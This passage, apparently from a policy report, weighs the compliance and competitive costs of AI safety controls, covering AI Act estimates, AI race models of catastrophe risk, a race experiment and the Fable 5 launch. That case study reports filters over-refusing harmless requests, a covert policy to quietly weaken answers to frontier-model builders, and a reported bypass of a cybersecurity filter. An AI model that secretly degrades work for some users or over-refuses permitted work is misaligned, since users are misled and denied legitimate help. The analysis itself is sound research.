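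The numbers spread anyway. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament who wanted a new assessment, changed "up to" to "at least €400,000" and calculated that this would take 40% of the profit of a firm with €10 million in sales. *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), by the Italian consultancy Intellera, modelled a firm with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the estimated cost was either €301,200 or about €4 million, depending on the assumptions. The larger figure is about 17% of the firm's revenue, which is what applying the 2021 percentage to all its sales would give.

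Papers from 2025 and 2026 still quote 17% and €400,000 without saying that the figures are for a firm with nothing in place. An industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, repeats the familiar total in its headline. It also cites an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same number as their upper estimate for 2025, but for the whole world. The match may be a coincidence, but is worth checking before using the figure for Europe.

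### Estimates of savings

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including a postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. It claimed the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. An estimate like this applies the standard cost model in reverse, counting the hours that firms will no longer spend on reports and forms.

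The Commission earlier estimated that the high-risk rules would cost suppliers at most €500 million a year, plus perhaps €100 million for verification. On those figures, postponing the rules for a year saves suppliers at most €600 million, so most of the claimed €5 billion must come from somewhere else. This is quite possible, because the package also simplifies rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity reports. Alternatively, the 2021 total may have been too low, perhaps because it left out deployers. Postponement saves nothing for a company that has already done the work.

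The Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, objected that the estimate counts only one side. If the rules protect people from bad hiring decisions or faulty medical software, delaying them harms those people. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the €31 billion figure, which also left out the benefits. Voss similarly complains that the Commission's assessment of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, quantified the savings from having one set of rules but not what businesses would spend to comply. Politicians who favour a law and those who want to relax it can both produce a savings estimate, and neither kind is a full account.

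### California and New York

California requires its agencies to assess the economic impact of major regulations, and its privacy agency did so for rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The agency first estimated that compliance would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. In 2025 it narrowed the rules, for instance by covering only systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions, and the estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. The drop doesn't show that the first estimate was badly wrong, because the second was for a weaker rule and the difference partly reflects the protection the agency gave up.

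Senate Bill 53 went through the legislature as a bill, so it did not need this kind of assessment. The fiscal analyses that accompany bills in California cover the state's own budget. New York's equivalent for its RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, covers costs to state and local government. Lawmakers in both states could therefore see what enforcement might cost the public but not what companies would spend. The best evidence of compliance costs will probably be developers' actual spending, if they publish it.

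### How accurate past estimates were

Ex ante estimates are made before a rule applies, and ex post measurements are made afterwards. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared the two for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace safety regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only 3. Supporters of regulation often cite this result, and it does give some reason to be sceptical of alarming forecasts.

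The total cost of a rule is the cost per unit, say per factory or per tonne of pollution removed, multiplied by the number of units. For ordinary rules from the environmental and workplace agencies, estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Actual totals came out below the estimates largely because the rules had brought about less change than expected, either because companies did not fully comply or because the regulators had misjudged the baseline. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller too, so a lower total did not necessarily make the rule a better bargain.

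The forecasts were consistently too high for rules that put a price on the harm and let companies decide how to reduce it. Companies found cheaper methods than the regulators had imagined. The usual example is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which sold for much less in the 1990s than forecasters had expected, partly because cheaper rail transport made low-sulphur coal affordable far from the mines. Some AI controls may resemble this, since developers very quickly reduced the computing power their filters needed once they had a reason to.

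Rules that require documents and audits may instead cost more than regulators predict. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American companies report on their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost $91,000 a year per company, excluding the fee for the outside auditor's report. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found that its members' first-year cost averaged more than $4 million. The companies were large and the respondents had reason to complain, but neither fact can explain a gap of that size. The cost fell in later years as companies and auditors learned what the rule required.

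The GDPR is a milder case. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that the average small or medium-sized firm would pay €3,000 to €7,200 a year. A 2019 survey, which the Commission used, found that 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 in the first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000. Some of the difference is due to one-time set-up work in the first year. DataGrail, a privacy software company, reported much higher spending, but it sells help with compliance and would gain from a high figure.

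These few cases don't justify a standard correction in either direction, but a careful estimator would still treat parts of the AI Act differently. Requirements that engineers can meet with better software could well cost less than forecast. Sarbanes-Oxley is the closer comparison for quality systems, records and outside audits, and the first year of those could be expensive. Renda and colleagues left out most such first-year costs. They based their estimates on a market that had already adjusted, though they expected a shortage of qualified auditors to push up fees at first.

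### Fixed costs and small firms

A fixed cost is one that stays the same however much a firm sells. Reading a law takes about as many hours in a company of ten as in a company of ten thousand, but the large company spreads those hours over far more sales. To estimate the effect, Renda and colleagues split the cost of a new quality system and one product into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff. They assumed that half of most set-up costs were fixed, and all of the yearly ones. Using the top of their range:

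| Staff | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €252,000 | €25,200 |
| 50 | €319,000 | €6,400 |
| 100 | €401,000 | €4,000 |

The half-and-half split is an assumption, though any sizeable fixed part gives the same pattern. Even the Commission's lower figures would be a burden for very small firms. It reports that companies with fewer than ten employees produce €69,000 of value a year on average, so the €6,000 to €7,000 compliance cost for one high-risk system is about a tenth of that. For the average large company, which produces €71.6 million, it is about one-hundredth of one percent. Firms that build high-risk AI are presumably not average, so these shares are only rough.

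Large companies do not always have the advantage. The Commission notes that many AI systems are made to order for one customer and need new data and new tests each time, so a large supplier can't spread those costs over other sales either. It also expects small suppliers to gain more from a trusted legal standard because customers don't know their names. That is plausible, but the assessment contains no estimate of the gain.

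The standard cost model doesn't account for firms that leave a regulated market. Some small companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid high-risk products altogether. A firm that does so spends nothing on compliance, which lowers the law's estimated cost. Its customers lose a product they might have wanted, which is a benefit if the product was unsafe and a loss if it was safe.

Lawmakers often set a size threshold to spare smaller firms, which fixed compliance costs burden most. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement for an outside auditor's report on their financial controls. A threshold also gives growing companies a reason to stay just below it. Some French firms, for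 example, have stopped at 49 employees because further labour rules apply from 50.

The greater difficulty with exempting small firms is that harm does not depend on the size of the firm. The Commission rejected a full exemption for small suppliers because a handful of people can sell software that affects millions, and a faulty diagnostic tool is just as dangerous to a hospital patient if it comes from a start-up. It preferred to keep the duty and reduce the cost of complying, through free testing facilities, advice from regulators and certification fees that take account of a firm's size. In Intellera's model, this kind of public support cut the firm's cost from €301,200 to €229,444, or by about 24%. Participants in the CEPS workshop suggested letting small firms share a quality system, which would spread most of the fixed cost among them.

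## Calculating the competitive cost of acting alone

A legal rule raises costs for every company it covers, but a company that adopts a control voluntarily bears the cost alone, and it may lose more in market position than it spends on the control. Economists and game theorists have built models that estimate that loss when the control is a delay. These models rest more on assumptions than on market data, but they show what a company has to believe to conclude that a delay would cost too much.

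### Two early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, according to the restatement of the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

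Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. If the second takes no precautions, the first can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win, which leaves roughly an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could choose a safety level of almost 0.5. So the competitive disadvantage a precaution creates depends on how far ahead the company is. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information about one another's progress can increase it too.

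Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the term "safety tax", which they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It is the extra cost of deploying an AI system that acts on human values instead of an equivalent one that does not. In their model each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

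Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and α describe how productive safety work is. The exponent θ sets the size of the tax. If θ is 1, a company that doubles its model's performance gets half as much safety from the same spending. If θ is 0, there is no tax, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety cheaper. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a small tax, since few people will buy one that isn't safe. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model are in a similar position because their chatbots' mistakes cost them money.

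A large enough subsidy to one company makes the outcome safer, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it is free to be careful. But subsidizing a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the outcome more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues computed these results for values of θ that they chose, and nobody has measured θ for a real AI system.

### What a delay costs in Gan's model

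Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works in months, which makes the model easier to apply to an actual delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has three equal companies compete for a prize, which is commercial leadership. A company's chance of winning it depends on when each company reaches very advanced AI:

chance of the prize = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the companies)

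T is the month in which a company arrives, and κ (kappa) is how strongly the market rewards arriving early. If κ is 0, the winner is random, regardless of who arrives first. If κ is very large, the first company to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan's main value for κ is 0.075 per month. Only the gaps between arrival times matter, so delaying all three companies by a month would not change any company's chance of winning.

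Suppose the three companies would have arrived together, but company A alone waits a month. A's term in the formula falls from 1 to e^(−0.075), or 0.928, while its rivals' terms stay at 1. A's chance then falls from 33.3% to 0.928 ÷ (0.928 + 1 + 1), or 31.7%. A three-month delay reduces it to 28.5%.

A company that loses the prize still has a business. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Suppose, using invented figures, that the three companies are worth $1.2 trillion in total. Each keeps $200 billion whether or not it wins, and the winner gets another $600 billion, so each can expect $400 billion on average.

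| A's delay, with rivals carrying on | Chance of the prize | A's expected value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | $400 billion | none |
| One month | 31.7% | $390 billion | 2.5% |
| Six weeks | 31.1% | $386 billion | 3.4% |
| Three months | 28.5% | $371 billion | 7.2% |
| Twelve months | 16.9% | $301 billion | 24.7% |

A month's delay loses $10 billion, thousands of times the price of an audit, so a company can reasonably object to the delay rather than the fee. But even at this value of κ, a company that waits six weeks loses about 3% of its value and keeps nearly all of its chance at the prize. An executive who predicts that such a delay would let a competitor take the market is assuming a much larger κ.

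A company can also convert the computing power a control uses into a delay. In Gan's baseline, research on more capable models takes 50% of computing, customers take 45% and safety research takes 5%. Moving one percentage point away from capability research delays arrival by 0.11 months, or about three days. Anthropic's 2025 filter added 23.7% to the cost of serving customers, which would be nearly 11 percentage points of all computing. If all of that came out of capability research, the company would arrive about six weeks late. The 2026 filter, at 1%, would delay it by a day and a half. Both delays are upper limits, since a company could buy more chips or raise its prices.

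### The hurdle for accepting a delay

Whether A should accept the loss depends on how much danger the delay removes. Gan models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe that destroys all three companies could occur during this period. Gan measures the risk as a cumulative hazard, H, the sum of the monthly rates of danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

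Slowing down lowers the hazard in this model because safety research has more time to progress before each new level of capability. Gan's "value of a month" is how much the hazard would fall if every company took one extra month.

Company A compares two things. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to it, because money sooner is better than money later, and another 2.5% through its better chance at the prize. That makes 2.75%. On the other side is the danger its speed adds, but A is only one of three developers, so its own month changes the industry's hazard by only a third of the value of a month. A therefore waits only if a third of that value is at least 2.75%, which means the whole of it must be at least 8.25%. Gan's general formula for this hurdle is

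Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies the sum is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

A common rule that made all three companies wait would leave their chances of the prize unchanged, and the industry would count all of the danger. The hurdle would then be just r, or 0.25%, so the companies together would accept a month's delay even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 74.9%. A company acting alone faces a hurdle 33 times as high, even with the same beliefs about the danger. It would accept the delay only if a month's wait by all three would lower the probability to 72.9% or less.

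Both hurdles include only the companies' own losses, not deaths and damage outside the industry. A government that counted those harms too would accept delays that even the common rule rejects.

In the full calculation, the three racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. That rule is close to a ban, since capability research gets only 0.06% of computing. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

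The hurdle rises with the number of competitors, from 5.0% a month with two companies to 10.6% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about competition from a different assumption. In Gan's model, a new competitor brings its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more companies and find that more of it goes to speed. They also identify a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though each expects to be worse off for it.

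Controls other than delay still help in Gan's model, though less than they would if companies didn't react. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the racing companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Audits of safety work, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, don't change the hurdle.

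### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies often say that holding back alone would be pointless because their competitors would carry on. Gan tests this by fixing one company's capability research at a low level and letting the other two choose their best response. All three start at 50% of computing and a 75% risk. The last column shows the result of applying Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize to each case.

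| Restrained company's research | Rivals' research | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Share of the common rule's gain | Its chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |

Gan concludes correctly that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but the restrained company is a third of the industry and achieves a little under a third of the gain. Its rivals don't cancel out its effort either. In the first row they slow down too, so the risk falls to 57%. If they had kept to their old pace, it would have fallen only to about 61%.

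The restrained company also loses less than its chance of the prize suggests, because it is now more likely to survive to collect what it wins. In the $1.2 trillion industry, it originally had a 25% chance of surviving with an expected $400 billion, for an overall expected value of $100 billion. If it cuts research to 10%, it has a 32% chance of surviving with about $317 billion. Its expected value is then $101 billion, or about $99 billion after allowing for its later arrival, so it gives up almost nothing. If it cuts research to 0.06%, the same calculation gives about $79 billion, a serious loss.

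This result depends on a catastrophe already being very likely. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small restraint by slowing down if the assumed prize is more than three times what each company keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is less. The baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount.

### Where κ comes from

Gan's figure for κ, 0.075, is the value that makes three companies choose to put 50% of their computing into capability research. Gan did not observe it in any market, and the 50% is itself an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed rules to slow AI development. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and reports what happens when they change.

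The fit also determines only the product of κ and the size of the prize, not each separately. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ has to be 0.15, and a month's delay lowers A's chance to 30.1% instead of 31.7%. The expected loss stays at about $10 billion because the smaller prize offsets the larger drop in A's chance of winning it.

The assumed chance of catastrophe matters far more. Gan infers from the companies' behaviour that the reward for being early must be large, since they race at this pace despite an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance, the hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. By the same formula, κ is then only about 0.01, so a month's delay lowers A's chance from 33.3% to 33.1% and costs it a little over $1 billion. The estimated competitive loss falls to about an eighth without any new evidence about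 customers or rivals. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ fits.

The 0.075 figure therefore doesn't show that competition is fierce. Companies might race because their leaders think the danger is small or because they enjoy building things, and the method would count all of this as an effect of the prize. Gan's formula is still useful to a company that knows how many customers it lost the last time it released a model three months late. It can calculate κ from that loss and check whether the loss it now predicts is consistent with that value.

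### When rivals slow down without a government

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh recount the exchange and ask whether rivals might stop without such an agreement. In their model, two companies develop a technology that could destroy both, and each can stop for good at any time.

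A company in this model compares how much another month of development would raise its future profits with the chance of disaster that month. If the gain is 3% and the chance of disaster is 2%, it continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the chance of disaster passes 3%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each company can see immediately what the other does, both stop at that point, because either can stop first knowing that the other will then have no reason to go on alone.

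The argument depends on quick detection and trust. If news of a stop travels slowly, or if each company strongly suspects that the other would never stop, the two can end up racing until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, faster detection can even make things worse for a while, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

In a later paper the companies can slow down and speed up again as they like. Here, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety measures improve at a steady speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which companies can develop AI. There is danger only while AI is ahead of the safety measures. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two numbers:

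- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. The danger is too small to outweigh the growth they would give up, even if both slowed down.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety can last. Each company holds back because the other would start racing again if it didn't.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last. A company gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival does not.

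With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a danger of 0.9.

These results provide a rough check on the claim that rivals would never slow down. The claim is most believable from a company that thinks the danger is small. A company that calls the danger grave, and expects its rivals to agree, has to explain why they would ignore a threat to their own survival. It may have a good explanation, such as that the rivals do not in fact share its view of the danger or cannot see what it is doing. The rivals' reason to slow down also depends on the disaster ruining the companies themselves. If an AI system could help someone attack a city but its developer would stay in business, the developer has much less reason to hold back.

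Secrecy matters most in the middle range. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this gap is, the larger the lead a company can build before anyone notices. Past a certain length, companies stop holding back. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the gap. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives them a reason to cut corners. A company that can respond also has a reason to slow down when it learns that a rival has done so.

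### Whose computing power should go to safety

Gan's racing model puts no value on serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate what a company loses by moving computing power from customers to safety. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), addresses this with a model in which a regulator divides one company's computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting both the delay and the service that customers lose.

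If the company takes computing for safety work from customers, its development dates don't change, so it doesn't fall behind its competitors. Taking the same amount from capability research gives safety work more time and removes about 25% more hazard, but it also delays the finished AI, and customers lose the benefits of having it sooner. The size of that loss depends on how much of the research computing could serve customers once development is over. If customers would then have more than 63.5% of all computing, it is better to take the computing from them now. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

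In the main example, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service over the 18 months. At a constant rate, that would be enough to raise safety research from 5% to nearly 15% of computing. Doing more of the extra research early works better, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Cutting capability research as well would lower these probabilities by less than one further percentage point.

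The answer changes for a company that already spends most of its computing on research. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its computing costs outside paying customers. A research share above 64% makes research the cheaper source, even if customers could later use everything it freed. On those figures, a company in Anthropic's position that wants more safety work should take the computing from its own research first, but that is also the choice that loses it time against its rivals. The companion paper can't resolve this conflict because it contains no prices or revenue and represents all competition as a 12-month limit on delay.

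### A laboratory race

The models assume that companies calculate. To see what people do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of volunteers play a simplified race for money, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe.

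The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

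The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people facing a 90% maximum risk to play more safely than people facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. People who showed a liking for gambling in a separate test were also no more likely to choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

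The remaining findings come from looking through the data afterwards. The clearest is that players copied each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The link looks weaker in another analysis that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. There the odds were about 1.3 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

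The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates suggest the opposite, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. All the factors together explained very little of the variation between choices.

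The rules also strongly favoured racing. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a game, each earns 9 points and half of the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even at a 60% maximum risk, that player can expect about 103 points. In Gan's terms, this is a race with a very large κ, where even the smallest lead wins. A company that would lose 2% or 3% of its value by waiting a month has a much weaker incentive to race.

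The experiment also cannot show how much competition itself contributes, because every player had a rival. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an unsafe AI system can hurt other people. They were also members of the public playing for a few pounds, with no customers, regulators or colleagues to answer to. Han received some funding from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, although the researchers did publish the fact that their own predictions had failed.

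People who saw their opponent choose Safe were more likely to choose Safe themselves, which is the finding most relevant to a company deciding whether to act alone. If executives behave at all like this, some rivals may follow a company that openly adopts a control. Its competitive loss would then be smaller than predicted by a formula that holds the rivals' pace fixed.

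## Checking claims of lost customers and lost time against evidence

To use Gan's formula for competitive loss, a company needs evidence of how many customers it loses by being more careful than its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 doesn't help, because its example of lost market share is an argument about incentives without a figure. A company that rejects a real control for fear of losing customers should be able to offer firmer evidence.

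### Kinds of evidence

A company knows its own customers better than outsiders do, so its statements about them matter, especially when they go against its interest. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because its filters divert so much of that work. A seller has no reason to invent this, so it is good evidence that the filters have lost Anthropic part of one market. Predictions of ruin from a company lobbying against a law are weaker evidence, because the company has a strong reason to exaggerate.

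Customer surveys are a good way to find out what annoys people but a worse way to predict who will leave, because respondents can threaten to leave without doing it. Asking people who have already cancelled gives better answers.

Payment records and usage logs show what customers did, but not why. They can also mislead about whether a company lost a customer. If a chemist switches from Fable to Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, a count of Fable users will show a loss even though Anthropic kept the customer.

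Release dates are the easiest way to test a claim about lost time, because anyone can check them. Anthropic revealed its first Mythos-class model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, so caution probably delayed public release by about two months at most. Caution may explain only part of that delay, because Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and rationed Fable among its subscribers at launch.

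The strongest evidence comes from cases where one company changes its safeguards, its rivals don't, and little else changes at the same time. An analyst can then compare the customers the change affects with similar customers it doesn't. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards three times in the two months after launch, which would have made it an excellent case if the US government had not forced the model off the market partway through that period.

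### A deliberately cautious launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong filters and gave Mythos, which has fewer filters, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier models, and distillation, which means training a competing model on a better model's answers. When a filter stopped a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead and the user saw a notice.

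Filters like these have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made Fable's cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find this frustrating. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything, and it said in August that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

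The commercial cost of the wide margin therefore depends on the baseline. The margin lost Anthropic some use compared with an unfiltered Fable, but Anthropic says the alternative was a later release, in which case the margin gained it time. Under Gan's main assumptions, a month's delay costs a company about 2.5% of its value, so a filter that avoids such a delay could put off quite a few customers and still be commercially worthwhile. Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic would have waited.

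### How much use the filters diverted

On launch day, Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions. Its earlier research on the cheaper weapons filter reported a figure of 0.05% of queries. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that false positives rose a hundredfold.

The 0.05% is for a filter against weapons alone, while Fable's filters also covered hacking and nearly all biology and chemistry. The unit changed too, and a session, like an agent's task, gives a filter many chances to flag something. If a session has 10 queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is

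1 − 0.9995¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Counting by session therefore explains a factor of ten in this example. To reach 5%, the rate per query would also have to rise about tenfold, to 0.5%, which is plausible for filters this broad. Counting by session could explain the whole gap only if the average session had about 103 queries. Some agents run sessions that long, but few people chatting do. Since "less than 5%" is an upper limit, the real rise may be smaller.

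The 5% figure also dates from launch day, so it presumably covers people who had early access to the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* compiles results from outside testers, who recorded higher rates on their own material.

| Material | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| Early use, according to Anthropic | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' index of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
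| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary use does, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. They do show that customers in biology and security had a reason to leave. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, scored Fable at 75.14% overall when Opus answered the refused questions and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. The filters barely changed the overall score, so other customers had little reason to leave.

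The agent test compares Fable directly with a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the tasks that Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the diverted tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. The filters therefore widened Fable's deficit from one percentage point to two, but Fable was already behind on the tasks it handled alone. Testers need both comparisons to tell whether a safeguard made a company lose its lead, since a low score with the filters on might reflect a weaker model.

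For 30 days, Anthropic keeps everything that customers send to Fable, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests because of this safeguard. A named user's refusal for a stated reason is better evidence of loss than a large number of complaints. Businesses with confidential data may have made the same choice without announcing it.

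### Complaints, and a restriction nobody could see

Many complaints were about plainly harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to the older model. The same question soon got a normal answer. The newsletter judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model, so Fable is a fair test of how many customers and how much time strict filters lose.

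The angriest complaints were about a much rarer restriction. Anthropic had disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page safety document that it would weaken Fable's answers to people who seemed to be building frontier models, without telling them. In the original wording, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the restriction "appalling", and that the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage".

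The day after launch, Anthropic agreed to make the filter visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden filter can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic said choosing the hidden filter had been the wrong trade-off and apologised. From that week it sent flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives.

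How strongly people complained had little to do with how much use was affected. Filters that interrupted up to 5% of sessions drew grumbling, while a restriction on 0.03% of traffic drew accusations of sabotage. Much of the anger was about secrecy, so not all of it should be counted against safety controls. Some critics objected to the restriction itself, which stayed in place. Willison wanted it dropped, and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was still using its best model to advance its own AI while hindering everybody else.

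Howard's point affects how to count Anthropic's losses, because this control also holds back its rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the safety reason that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. But Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Ball thought the policy would strengthen the suspicion that safety is an excuse for monopoly. The safety and commercial motives could both be real. Anthropic may have lost some researchers' business over the restriction, but it can't reasonably present a measure that slows its competitors as a pure competitive sacrifice.

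### The suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

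The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic called the finding minor, and its tests showed that several weaker models could do the same things. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes a different account from White House adviser David Sacks, who said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

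The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. The dates put the episode at about 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

| Period | What customers lost | Cause |
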